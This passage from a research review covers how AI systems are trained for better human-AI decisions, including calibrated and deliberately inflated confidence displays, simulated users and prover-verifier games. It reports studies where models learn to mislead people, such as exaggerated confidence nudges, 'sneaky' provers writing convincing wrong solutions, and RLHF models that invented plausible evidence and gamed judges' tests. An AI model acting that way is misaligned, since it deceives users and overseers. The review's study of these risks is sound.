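where P is the predicted probability that the person changes their response, h is the first response, h′ is the predicted new one and l is log-loss. Gradient descent can do this because both P and h′ vary smoothly with the displayed confidence. The behaviour model stays fixed during this step, and training adjusts only two numbers. The resulting curve jumps at 50%, which means that even very hesitant advice appears fairly confident.

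### A person who underweights advice

Vodrahalli and colleagues give the example of a person who adopts advice only if its stated confidence exceeds their own by more than 10 percentage points. Suppose a doctor is correct on 70% of a group of cases and is 70% confident in each. The AI is correct on 76% of them and displays that figure as its confidence. The doctor ignores its advice because the displayed confidence would have to be above 80%. If the AI displays 81% instead, the doctor adopts its answers and is correct 76% of the time.

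The exaggeration makes the doctor overconfident in these answers, which they now hold with 81% confidence instead of the unexaggerated 76%. The average log-loss is 0.61 if the doctor keeps their own answers, 0.56 if they adopt the AI's at 81%, and 0.55 if they adopt the AI's at 76%. So the exaggeration removes little of the benefit of adopting the AI's answers.

If a doctor is right 85% of the time and an AI is right 86% of the time, the AI would have to display about 96% confidence to persuade the doctor. Log-loss would then rise from 0.42 to 0.49, so it is better to display the honest figure, even though exaggerating it would raise accuracy by one percentage point. For someone who follows advice too readily, it can be best to understate the AI's confidence. But the experiments used the same transformation for everyone, so it couldn't adjust for these differences.

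### The measured gains

The researchers recruited 50 new US participants for each task and randomly showed them the original or the transformed confidence. The transformed confidence improved accuracy on nearly all the tasks, with the largest gains on paintings and cities, where the advice was best. The researchers then repeated those two tasks with 50 UK participants each. With the transformed confidence, final accuracy was 8.5 percentage points higher on paintings and 1.7 points higher on cities. Across both countries, the gain was statistically significant.

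These trials partly address the usual worry about behaviour models, that people may react differently once training has changed the advice. But a further test with 100 people on the painting task suggests that the gains may come simply from showing people high confidence. One group saw every recommendation at the same, nearly certain, confidence. Their accuracy rose from 70.3% to 81.5%, compared with 69.9% to 82.7% for the group with the optimised display and 69.0% to 79.2% for the group with the original one. After adjustment for people's first responses, the constant and optimised displays gave about the same improvement.

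People can't use a constant confidence figure to decide which advice to doubt. The transformed display may therefore have helped mainly by getting people to follow an adviser that was much more accurate than they were. The advice on paintings was right 90% of the time, so accepting all of it would have given better accuracy than any group achieved. The researchers had also told participants in the original study that the advice was about 80% accurate. If they told people the same in the trials, the higher displayed confidence partly made up for a stated accuracy that was too low for paintings and cities.

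### When calibrated confidence isn't enough

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, try to explain why calibrated confidence can serve people badly. They assume that a rational person's decisions are monotone, meaning that if a doctor would treat a patient at some combination of their own confidence and the AI's, they would also treat a patient for whom either figure was higher and neither was lower. They prove that there are cases where the AI is perfectly calibrated and the doctor's confidence is a sensible guide on its own, yet every monotone way of combining the two is worse than the best possible way.

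A simplified version of their example has 600 patients. The doctor should treat those who are more likely than not to be ill.

| Patients | Doctor's confidence in illness | AI's confidence in illness | Share who are ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | Medium | 20% | 20% |
| 100 | Medium | 50% | 80% |
| 100 | High | 50% | 20% |
| 200 | High | 80% | 80% |

The AI is calibrated, because half of the 200 patients it rates at 50% are ill. The doctor's confidence is also informative, since 40% of the medium group and 60% of the high group are ill. The best policy treats the second and fourth rows and makes the right decision for 80% of patients. But a doctor who treats the second row would also treat the third, where they are more confident and the AI's rating is the same. The best monotone policy makes the right decision for only 70%. This pattern could occur if a symptom that alarms the doctor has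 a harmless cause in the third-row patients.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call the AI's confidence aligned with the person's if the true chance of illness never falls when either or both rise. The maximum alignment error is the size of the largest violation, which is 0.6 here (0.8 − 0.2). They prove that a monotone policy can perform nearly as well as the best policy when violations are small.

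Their remedy is multicalibration, which means calibrating the AI within each of several groups, in this case each level of the doctor's confidence. The AI would then display 80% for the second row and 20% for the third. A doctor who treats whenever the AI's figure is above 50% would make the right decision for 80% of patients. Unlike Vodrahalli and colleagues' transformation, multicalibration makes the displayed figure more truthful. The drawback is that the system needs the doctor's confidence level before it can show its own.

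Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez checked the theory on 15,063 judgements by 471 people, from an earlier dataset on the same four tasks. People given advice did better than the advice alone only on the cities task, where alignment was best. The tasks differ in many other ways, though, and the researchers advise caution about this result.

### The card game

The same researchers later varied alignment directly in an experiment, reported in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025). In each of 24 rounds, participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile would be red or black. They then saw the AI's confidence that it was red and could change their guess. The study recruited 703 people, about 100 for each of four groups and the rest to supply data for multicalibration.

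The AI was perfectly calibrated in the first three groups. The researchers varied alignment by biasing which cards people saw. In the worst-aligned group, people saw too few red cards when the pile had more red than the AI's figure implied, and too many when it had less. The maximum alignment error was 0.20 in this group, compared with 0.06 in an unbiased group and 0.10 in a group with the opposite bias.

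When people's first guess was not the best one for the pile, the two better-aligned groups switched to the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often than the worst-aligned group. The fourth group saw the same misleading cards as the worst-aligned group, but with multicalibrated confidence. Multicalibration cut the maximum error to 0.12 but improved the final guesses by only about 2 points.

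The larger gain probably doesn't come from the mechanism in the theorem. The researchers calculated how well an ideal monotone player could have done in each group and found barely any difference. The biased cards in the worst-aligned group also pulled people's beliefs towards the AI's figure, so misled people saw a number that seemed to confirm their guess and had little reason to change it. The multicalibrated group, where only the AI's figures differed, is a cleaner test and supports a much smaller benefit.

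Alignment may matter more over repeated use. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) studies how quickly a decision-maker can learn when to trust the AI. With four levels of human confidence and 12 of AI confidence, the decision-maker has to learn about 48 combinations separately. If alignment is perfect, they need to learn only four thresholds, one for each level of their own confidence.

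They measure regret, the total payoff lost during learning compared with the best policy. Over T decisions, with H levels of human confidence and B levels of AI confidence, regret can grow at least in proportion to √(H × B × T) in the worst case. Under perfect alignment, their algorithm keeps regret to the order of √(H × T × log T), however many levels the AI uses. On data from two studies with people, the algorithm could do better than one that assumed no alignment, even when alignment was imperfect. The learner in these tests was an algorithm that was given the right answer after every decision, so the results don't show how fast a doctor would learn.

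### Calibration and ranking

Calibration concerns whether the confidence figures are right on average. A separate property, metacognitive sensitivity, is how well an AI's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy: How AI Metacognitive Sensitivity improves AI-assisted Decision Making*, measure it by the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. They also call this AUC, but it compares the AI's right and wrong answers, while the AUC in earlier sections compared patients with different outcomes. A value of 0.5 means confidence is no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, and 1 means it separates them perfectly.

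Raising every figure by a fixed rule, as Vodrahalli and colleagues did, can't improve this ranking because it keeps the figures in the same order. A companion paper by the same researchers, *The Importance of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Li and Steyvers, 2025), points out that developers can often correct calibration after training, but improving the ranking usually requires changing the model.

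A less accurate AI can be the better adviser if its confidence ranks its right answers above its wrong ones. Suppose a person is right 60% of the time, whether or not the AI is right. One AI is right 70% of the time but gives every answer the same confidence. The person does best by always following it, so the team is right 70% of the time. A second AI is right 60% of the time, but its confidence perfectly separates its right answers from its wrong ones. The person can follow it on the 60% of cases it gets right and use their own judgement on the other 40%. They get 60% of those right, which is 24% of all cases, so the team is right 84% of the time.

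Real confidence figures are less clear-cut. Li and Steyvers assume that confidence follows a bell curve on the log-odds scale, centred higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The person follows the AI above the point where it becomes more reliable than they are. Then

team accuracy = human accuracy × share of cases the person keeps + share of cases where the person follows the AI and it is right

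By their formula, if the second AI has an AUC of 0.8, the person keeps about 45.5% of cases and follows the AI on the rest, and the team is right about 71% of the time. This is only slightly better than with the first AI, so an AUC of 0.8 roughly makes up for 10 points of accuracy. The advantage also depends on how often the person is right. Someone who is almost always wrong should follow the AI every time, so they are better off with the more accurate AI.

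Li and Steyvers tested this with 110 people, who watched moving dots and judged which of four colours was most common. Each person worked through 100 trials with one of five simulated AIs and saw the right answer after each trial:

| AI accuracy | AI's AUC | People before advice | People after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% |
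| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% |

The AI that was right 55% of the time was a better adviser than the three more accurate AIs with weaker ranking. However, its AUC of 0.99 is close to perfect, and developers may rarely face such a large trade-off between accuracy and ranking. Across 102 versions of openly available language models, accuracy and AUC on one reading test had a correlation of 0.84, so the more accurate models also tended to rank their answers better.

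### Deception and repeated use

Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that inflating an AI's confidence can mislead users, and say that their method is not currently suitable for practical use. They also suggest thinking of the altered figure as a nudge. People don't handle probabilities well, so someone who reads "70%" may not understand what it means, and a different number might convey it better.

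This defence works only if the person uses the figure just to choose an answer. Suppose the doctor in the earlier example should perform a risky operation only when the diagnosis is at least 80% certain. If the AI displays 81% for a diagnosis that is 76% certain, the doctor will operate when they should not. A developer could add a penalty for such mistakes to the loss, but would have to know in advance every decision the figure might influence.

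Inflated confidence figures can also make people's answers worse. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024), 126 people identified cities from photographs with an AI that was right 70% of the time. When its average displayed confidence was 70%, advice raised people's accuracy by 11.9 points. When it was 80%, the gain was 7.2 points, because people accepted more wrong advice. Understating confidence at 60% reduced the gain to 6.5 points. This AI was much less accurate than the advice on paintings in Vodrahalli and colleagues' trials, which may explain why persuading people to accept more of its advice reduced the gain.

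Only 26% of those who worked with the overconfident AI recognised its overconfidence. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told another 126 people whether the AI's confidence was too high, too low or about right, and gave them feedback during practice. About 74% of the overconfident group now recognised the problem, but the group also trusted the AI's answers less and rejected more good advice, so its results did not improve significantly. Telling people that the confidence they see is distorted may therefore be more honest but still not improve their results.

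People can also discover a distortion from experience. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023), people bet up to 10 cents on whether an AI's answer was right, for each of 60 questions. One group saw five confidently wrong answers in a row after the tenth question. They bet 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents in a group that saw none, and after the errors they earned 4.0 cents per question instead of 5.2. Their trust recovered very slowly. The researchers see no contradiction with Vodrahalli and colleagues, who did not study effects over time. Five such errors in a row are also much easier to notice than a modest exaggeration spread over many cases.

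With steady feedback, people may learn to discount an AI's stated confidence. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, asked 200 people to judge from an AI's confidence alone whether its answer was right. Over 50 trials, accuracy rose from 55% to 87% with an overconfident AI and from 62% to 86% with one whose confidence wasn't shifted up or down. People had much more trouble when higher confidence meant the AI was more likely to be wrong, and 44% of that group failed to learn the pattern.

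If the doctor who needs to see 81% learns to read it as 76%, they will go back to ignoring the advice, and the developer will have to exaggerate further to get the same effect. Doctors in a hospital might learn this more slowly than the people in *Learning to Trust*, who found out the right answer immediately. Their task was also unusually easy to learn, since someone who knew the pattern could have been right 97% of the time.

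The confidence an AI displays may also change people's confidence in their own judgement. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices estimated the probability that images of white blood cells were cancerous. They practised with an AI that was 94% accurate, then worked without it. During practice, one group saw the AI's original confidence, which was too low for its accuracy. Another saw calibrated confidence, which was often close to certain, and a third saw only the AI's answers. Only the first group became better calibrated, with its calibration error falling from 0.063 to 0.041. All three groups improved in accuracy by about 3 points.

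The most useful distortion for teaching was therefore to understate the AI's confidence, whereas Vodrahalli and colleagues overstated it to get advice accepted. The same paper cites an experiment in which people's self-confidence moved towards the AI's average confidence as they worked with it and stayed there afterwards. This made most of the initially overconfident participants worse calibrated. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) warns that if people's confidence follows the AI's too closely, it becomes unclear which of them is better at which tasks. That would make both human-aligned calibration and Mahmood and colleagues' training weights less effective, because they use people's own confidence to identify where advice can help.

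## Language models trained on what their users achieve

When an AI writes a report or holds a conversation, it gives no single recommendation to accept, and often no confidence figure to adjust. Developers therefore use reinforcement learning to train it to write text that gets a higher score, called a reward. They usually base this reward on people's judgements of single replies, but several groups have based it on what happens after someone reads the text, such as whether the finished document is good or whether the reader predicts something correctly.

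### Crediting a reply with the finished conversation

Written out, the score that Wu and colleagues give a finished conversation in *CollabLLM* is

score = match between the final result and the user's goal − min(λ × length, 1) + rating

For a mathematics problem, the match is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Length is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) the user has to read and write. λ sets the penalty per token, and the total penalty is capped at 1. The rating is a score from 0 to 1 for how engaging the conversation was.

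Each reply's score is the average score of several simulated continuations of the conversation, in which GPT-4o-mini plays the user. The simulated user has a goal that the assistant can't see and instructions to match the style of the user's earlier messages. Simulating every conversation to its end would take a lot of computation, so the researchers limit how many turns they look ahead. On document editing, looking ahead gave better results than scoring the reply immediately, and they found two turns a good compromise between benefit and computation.

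In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words, without saying how to handle capitals or very common words. One reply gives code immediately, on the assumption that the user wants everything in lower case and the common words removed. The other asks the user what to do. A language model rating helpfulness scored the code higher. A test of whether the code worked gave both replies zero, because the assumption was wrong and the question contained no code. A reward that simulated the rest of the conversation scored the question well above the code, because the simulated user's answer led to code that worked.

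A weakness of the formula is that the rating counts as much as the result. For example, an engaging conversation that ends with a wrong answer, with a rating of 0.9 and a length penalty of 0.2, scores 0.7. A tedious conversation that ends with the right answer, with a rating of 0.2 and a penalty of 0.6, scores only 0.6. Training on this reward would favour the first conversation.

Wu and colleagues used the reward in several ways, and online direct preference optimisation was the most successful overall. It compares two possible replies at the same point in a conversation and makes the one with the higher reward more probable. "Online" means the model keeps generating new replies and simulated conversations as it changes.

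### Simulated gains and a study with 201 people

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on three tasks. In the first, the simulated user wanted a document resembling one of 100 published articles, and the match was BLEU, which measures how many short sequences of words two texts share. The others used 600 programming problems, scored by running the code, and 200 hard mathematics problems, where a language model judged the answers. They compared the trained model with the original and with the original plus an instruction to ask questions:

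| Model | Documents (BLEU) | Programs that passed | Mathematics correct | Interactivity on documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 32.2 | 9.3% | 11.0% | 46 |
| Told to ask questions | 35.0 | 11.0% | 12.5% | 62 |
| Trained on the multi-turn reward | 36.8 | 13.0% | 16.5% | 92 |

Wu and colleagues report that training improved task performance by an average of 18.5% relative to the better of the two untrained versions. The absolute gains were 1.8 BLEU points, 2 percentage points on programs and 4 on mathematics. If the test covered all 200 mathematics problems, the trained model solved eight more, which could be chance. Interactivity rose much more, but another model rated it, and the training reward included a similar rating.

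These tests involved no real users, but in another study 201 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk each wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of the three assistants, over at least eight turns. They then rated the document and the conversation from 1 to 10. People who had the trained assistant were 17.6% more satisfied than those with the original model and spent 10.4% less time. They rated their documents 8.5 on average, and 56.9% of them rated the document "very good", compared with 39.3% of those with the original model.

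The time saved is a measured benefit, but the writers rated the quality of their own work, and those who enjoyed the conversation may have rated it more highly.

Training an assistant to ask questions can also make it ask them when the request is already clear. Wu and colleagues took the model they had trained on programming and tested it on questions about short texts, some of them ambiguous. It asked for clarification on 52.8% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16.3% for the original model, but answered only 72.3% of the clear ones directly, down from 90.4%. Some participants in the user study complained that the assistant asked for information they had already given.

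### How simulated users differ from people

In these simulations GPT-4o-mini was playing a role, and role-playing simulators can be poor substitutes for real people. Suh and colleagues found that training an assistant against a role-playing model did not improve its results with real people. To investigate why, they tested that assistant, and another trained on a simulator fitted to real users' messages, with both simulators. Language models scored the assistants out of 100. With the role-playing simulator, the assistant trained on it scored 88.5 and the other scored 88.7. With the fitted simulator, the scores were 72.9 and 82.5.

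They attribute this to the role-playing model being too predictable. It cooperates and writes well-organised follow-ups, so an assistant trained on it never has to deal with a user who withholds information or phrases things badly. That assistant's disadvantage grew as conversations with the fitted simulator went on.

They also tried to repair the role-playing simulator. The table gives the share of comparisons that each trained assistant won against the untrained one on 1,024 tasks from real conversations, again with language models as judges:

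| Simulated user in training | Comparisons won |
|---|---|
| Role-playing model | 55.4% |
| The same, with real users' opening messages | 59.9% |
| The same, with a personality such as "impatient" | 61.3% |
| Role-playing with a newer model of 32 billion parameters | 63.3% |
| Model fitted to real users' messages | 68.4% |
| The same, with 32 billion parameters | 75.0% |

A larger fitted simulator produced a significantly better assistant than a smaller one, probably because it reproduced real messages more closely. Replacing a smaller role-player with a more capable one, given the same personalities, did not significantly improve the assistant. The fitted simulator's advantage over simple role-play was largest in creative writing, where the assistant met 12.9 percentage points more of the requirements. The two methods did not differ significantly in mathematics and programming, which makes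 sense if success there depends mostly on solving the problem.

In *CollabLLM*, training against a role-playing simulator did help real people, in writing tasks that Suh and colleagues later copied. The two studies differ in ways that could explain their different results. *CollabLLM*'s reward compared the result with an actual article and penalised length, while Suh and colleagues' reward used only language models' ratings. Suh and colleagues' participants also saw two replies side by side at every turn and picked the better one. This may undervalue an assistant that asks a clarifying question which helps two turns later, the behaviour *CollabLLM* trains for. Nobody seems to have tested each simulator with each reward and measured the finished documents.

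*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares simulators directly with people. In the study, 451 people and 31 language models played the customer in 165 customer-service tasks, such as changing a flight. Each simulator received a score from 0 to 100 for how closely its behaviour, success rate and ratings of the service matched those of people. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7.

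The simulated customers were too polite and too alike. They tended to supply all their details at the start, and when the AI agent made a mistake, they changed approach instead of objecting. As a result, the agent succeeded more often with them than with people. They also rated the agent too highly. GPT-5.1 overestimated how human-like the agent seemed by 55% of the rating scale, and its overall quality by 18%. A developer who used such a model as both user and judge would therefore inflate the agent's score in two ways.

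UserLM-8B's score on Zhou and colleagues' index complicates Suh and colleagues' conclusion. This simulator was fitted to real users' messages in much the same way as theirs, but it scored only 62.0, below many general-purpose models that were simply told to play a customer. It may have scored badly because people's everyday messages to a chatbot contain few customer-service calls. A simulator's resemblance to people on an index may also differ from its usefulness for training, which is why Suh and colleagues argue for judging a simulator by how well the assistant trained with it works with people. That test is expensive because it needs a new user study for every simulator.

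Zhou and colleagues told their participants what the customer wanted, so the participants were acting, and real customers may differ from simulators more than these figures suggest. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compares 24 simulators with real users on coding and writing tasks and also finds a large gap. The simulators leave out some common behaviours and show others that real users don't. Combining two simulators that missed different behaviours closed part of the gap.

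A reward based on task success avoids the problem of overly generous judges, but it can miss what users care about. In Zhou and colleagues' tasks, an automatic check compares the final state of the company's database with the expected one. Its results were only weakly related to how people rated the service. For example, the check doesn't distinguish between completing a request and correctly explaining that company policy forbids it, although the customer's experience is quite different.

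### Text that helps a reader forecast

Language models often state false things with complete confidence, and a reader who believes them may make a bad decision. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) train a model to include in its text how sure it is, with phrases such as "I estimate a 60% chance". They judge the text by the forecasts readers make from it.

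In their set-up, a model writes a paragraph z on some topic. Later, a reader faces a related question x with the right answer y, and uses the paragraph to put a probability on each possible answer. The reward is

log of the probability the reader gave to y

This is log-loss with the sign reversed, applied to the reader's probabilities instead of the model's. It is a proper score, so the best text leads the reader to the true probabilities.

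Suppose a patient's symptoms mean condition A in 80% of cases and condition B in the rest. If the model's paragraph conveys this, the doctor forecasts 80% for A and 20% for B, and the average reward is −0.50. A paragraph that presents A as fact might lead the doctor to forecast 99% and 1%, for an average of −0.93. If the paragraph is so vague that the doctor forecasts 50% for each, the average is −0.69. Exaggeration and vagueness both lower the model's reward, whereas expected utility in the team-utility loss rewarded exaggeration.

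Band and colleagues would have preferred to reward the reader's decisions, but tracing a fact from a paragraph to a decision weeks later is impractical. They rely instead on a theorem from earlier work that someone with calibrated forecasts can correctly estimate the average loss of each option, so the best policy is to choose the option with the lowest estimate.

Training has two stages. The first teaches the model to state how confident it is. The model writes many paragraphs on the same topic, and a second model merges them into one. If 90% of the paragraphs name the same band as the answer, the merged version gives that answer with about 90% confidence. The original model then learns to write paragraphs like the merged ones.

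The second stage is reinforcement learning with the reward above. Asking people for forecasts on every paragraph would be too slow, so two small language models serve as a surrogate reader. One lists the possible answers in the paragraph, and the other assigns a probability to each. These probabilities may not add up to 1, so a paragraph that led the surrogate to put 100% on three different answers would get the full reward if any of them was right. To prevent this, Band and colleagues subtract a penalty proportional to the distance between the sum and 1.

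They trained Llama 2 7B on trivia questions and compared it with a version trained on the same questions only to be correct. Online workers and, separately, a large language model read the paragraphs each version wrote and made forecasts from them. With both kinds of reader, forecasts based on the calibrated model's paragraphs were much better calibrated, and accuracy was as good or better. The result also held for science and biomedical questions, although only a simulated reader made those forecasts.

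Calibration training may have made the models' claims less precise. Band and colleagues asked for short biographies of 500 people, and a language model checking against Wikipedia found more of the calibrated models' claims to be true. They attribute this partly to vaguer claims, which are easier to get right. For example, a claim that someone contributed to motor racing is more likely to be true than one that names the team and the year.

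The readers were also told to ignore anything they already knew about the question. This isolates the effect of the text but removes the person's own contribution. A doctor would combine the paragraph with an examination of the patient, and might give "60%" too much or too little weight. The experiment shows that people can use the confidence expressed in a text to make a forecast, but it didn't test whether the text helps people with knowledge of their own make better decisions.

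### Pointing out what another adviser missed

A decision-maker often has a recommendation already and needs to know what it left out. In *ComplLLM*, Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026) train a language model to identify this missing information. In their main example, a doctor has both a radiologist's written report and an image model's estimate of heart trouble from a chest X-ray. The language model reads the report and lists the findings that the estimate doesn't reflect.

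They define the value of a set of findings as

best average payoff with the recommendation and the findings − best average payoff with the recommendation alone

Suppose 100 patients' X-rays all get an estimated 60% chance of illness, and 60 of the patients are ill. With only that estimate, the best policy is to treat all of them as ill, which is right for 60. Now suppose the report lists an enlarged heart for 50 of them, of whom 45 are ill, while only 15 of the other 50 are. Treating the first group as ill and the second as healthy is right for 45 + 35 = 80 patients, so the finding raises accuracy by 20 percentage points. A finding that predicts illness just as well but is already included in the 60% estimate would not raise it.

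To turn this into a reward, Guo and colleagues first have a language model list the findings in every report. They then fit a regression that predicts the outcome from the findings and the recommendation. For each past case, they look for the smallest set of findings that would have improved the decision most, and train the model to name those findings. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for the share of the possible improvement that its findings achieve, and gives it nothing if it mentions a finding that isn't in the text. If no finding would have helped, the model gets the full reward only if it mentions none.

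The findings used for training are chosen using the true outcome, so the model learns to pick evidence that points towards the answer it predicts. The list is therefore more one-sided than a neutral summary. This could help a person who would otherwise miss the evidence, but when the model predicts the wrong answer, its list will tend to support that answer.

The test with people used a different task, in which 232 online workers judged whether 28 conversations with a chatbot were toxic. They could read each conversation and saw the verdict of one demographic group of annotators. The right answer was the majority verdict of all annotators.

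| Extra help | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.8% |
| Findings from a method that ignores the existing verdict | 48.0% |
| A trained model's direct prediction | 48.2% |
| ComplLLM's findings | 60.9% |

The gain of 11 points is large, though it starts from the accuracy of a coin toss. The most surprising result is for the direct prediction, which contained the most information about the right answer, yet people did no better with it. Guo and colleagues suggest that people need information in a form they can interpret. The result fits the earlier evidence that people often overrule good advice, and it is a reason not to judge advice by its accuracy alone.

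The evidence from medicine is much more limited. Two physicians looked at six patients between them and judged most of the listed findings relevant. One noticed that the model had missed a patient's history of heart problems, and both thought one finding only half relevant. The researchers estimated the gain in diagnostic accuracy by regression, without measuring it in doctors' decisions. In a third test, another language model predicted whether a conference would accept a scientific paper. Its accuracy rose from 76.6% to 78.9% when it received the findings along with the paper and the human reviews.

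### Solutions that people can check

A person can also use an AI's answer well by checking it, if the working is clear enough. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that ordinary training can destroy this clarity. They rewarded a model from the GPT-4 family only for correct answers to primary-school mathematics problems. The model became more accurate, but it wrote longer solutions, solved each problem several times over and eventually became almost unintelligible. OpenAI's summary of the same work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), reports that people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors when they checked these solutions.

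The remedy is a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. In the main experiments the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's training computation. Each round has two steps:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using solutions from the provers of all earlier rounds.
2. The prover learns to convince the verifier. In half of its attempts it has to be "helpful" and give correct solutions, and in the other half "sneaky" and give incorrect ones that look correct.

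Wrong solutions that fool the verifier in one round are used to train it for the next, so the sneaky prover has to produce subtler ones. The helpful prover has to write solutions that even a small model can tell apart from convincing wrong ones. Kirchner and colleagues hoped that people would also find these solutions easier to check.

The prover's reward is based on the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score of the prover's other attempts at the same problem. If the difference is zero or negative, the reward is −1. If it is positive, the reward equals the difference when the solution fits the prover's role, and the negative of the difference when it doesn't. A helpful prover therefore gets −1 for a correct but unconvincing solution, but only −0.3 for a wrong solution that scores 0.3 above average. The researchers prioritised convincingness because training worked better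 that way, but this may be one reason the prover lost accuracy.

Human contractors judged the solutions, with 45 seconds for each. By the end of training, they could check the helpful prover's solutions as reliably as those of the model it started from, and the prover was considerably more accurate. But OpenAI reports that accuracy rose only half as much as it did with training for correctness alone. OpenAI's researchers call this loss a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the final accuracies as about 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for training for correctness alone.

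Whether the loss of accuracy is worthwhile depends on how the person uses the solutions. Suppose one model is right 80% of the time and another 60%, and a checker correctly judges 60% of the first model's solutions and 90% of the second's, whether the solutions are right or wrong. Out of 100 solutions from each model, the checker accepts 48 correct and 8 wrong ones from the more accurate model, and 54 correct and 4 wrong ones from the less accurate model. The less accurate model is therefore better for someone who checks. Someone who accepts everything does better with the more accurate model, getting 80 correct solutions instead of 60.

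A verifier with a tenth of the usual computation was too weak for training to be stable. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover became accurate but hard for people to follow. The method also produces a model skilled at writing subtly wrong solutions, and a developer might not want such a model. People seemed to find these solutions harder to catch in later rounds, although Kirchner and colleagues warn that this comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

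Kirchner and colleagues suggested that the loss of accuracy might disappear if one model solved the problem and another rewrote the solution for a reader. Kim and Lee tried this with a solver trained only to be correct and a "translator" that must keep the solver's answer. The translated solutions were 56.9% accurate, against 57.0% for the solver, while a single model trained by a method similar to Kirchner and colleagues' reached only 22.3%. That figure is so low that the training method is probably not the only cause. Kim and Lee point out that their single model had no room to reason before writing its proof.

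The solutions became shorter and better structured, but the study used only a small verifier, and no people, to measure whether they were easier to check. A translator can also make a wrong answer look tidy. To discourage this, the reward is lower for a very convincing translation when the solver's answer is wrong.

### Rewarding approval instead of correctness

Kirchner and colleagues also tried rewarding the prover for convincing the verifier, whether or not its answer was right. The prover's accuracy eventually collapsed, and they ended each round once it fell below 20%. A small verifier is easy to fool, but people can be fooled too. The most common way to train conversational models, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), rewards something close to people's approval. Developers collect people's judgements of replies, train a reward model to predict those judgements, and then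 train the language model to produce replies that the reward model scores highly.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how RLHF affects people's ability to spot a model's mistakes. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. The researchers knew the right answers, so they could measure whether the model was correct separately from whether people thought it was.

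For the questions, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from a public website where users compare chatbots. They had too few human judgements to train a reward model for programs. They had noticed that people check a program with two or three simple tests, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest of the roughly 34 tests available for each problem. This reward matched people's verdicts almost as well as two people's verdicts matched each other.

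The judges were 35 experienced readers, with three minutes per question, and 10 students who knew the programming language, with ten minutes per program. They earned more for correct verdicts. Training barely changed how often the models were right, but it changed the judges' verdicts a good deal:

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong answers judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
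| Questions, similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Approval rose for all three models, but the people using them were worse off because they accepted more wrong answers. In the first row, the judges were wrong more often than they would have been by guessing.

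Training made the models' errors harder to find. The judges weren't being careless, since they used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. On the questions, the trained models invented more plausible evidence, including statistics, and no longer contradicted themselves halfway through an argument. Their wrong programs were more tangled, so judges gave up reading them and relied on tests, which the programs passed. One program passed every test that a judge wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the judge's first test.

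Wen and colleagues then trained models on actual correctness instead. These models became more accurate, and their errors misled people far less often. The damage therefore came from the reward, not from reinforcement learning itself. The models were small by current standards, with about 7 billion parameters, and the judges had limited time. With more time they might have caught more errors, but many people spend less than three minutes on an AI's answer.

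The same doubt applies to the user studies of conversational assistants. In both *CollabLLM* and Suh and colleagues' comparison, users judged the assistant. The writer's satisfaction may be much of what matters for a blog post, but a user's satisfaction with a diagnosis or a program can rise while the result gets worse. A reward for helping users therefore needs a measure of success that doesn't depend on their opinion. Band and colleagues' reward and Guo and colleagues' both have one, because each compares the text's effect with a known answer. This limits them to questions whose answers eventually become known.

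Detecting misleading text after training may not solve this problem. Wen and colleagues tested a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. This kind of probe had been almost perfect at catching a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on their own models, which nobody had trained to deceive.

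## When training for the team pays, and what it costs in accuracy

Training for the team helped in some of these cases and hurt in others. The table compares each objective with ordinary training, or with people who lacked the extra help. A team that improved may still have done worse than the AI alone.

| Objective | AI's own accuracy | Team performance | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Beyond Accuracy*: predictable errors | No model trained | Higher scores with simpler error rules | Real |
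| Yan and colleagues' test of the new-error penalty | 1.0 point higher on ImageNet, 4.4 points lower on iNaturalist | Not measured | None |
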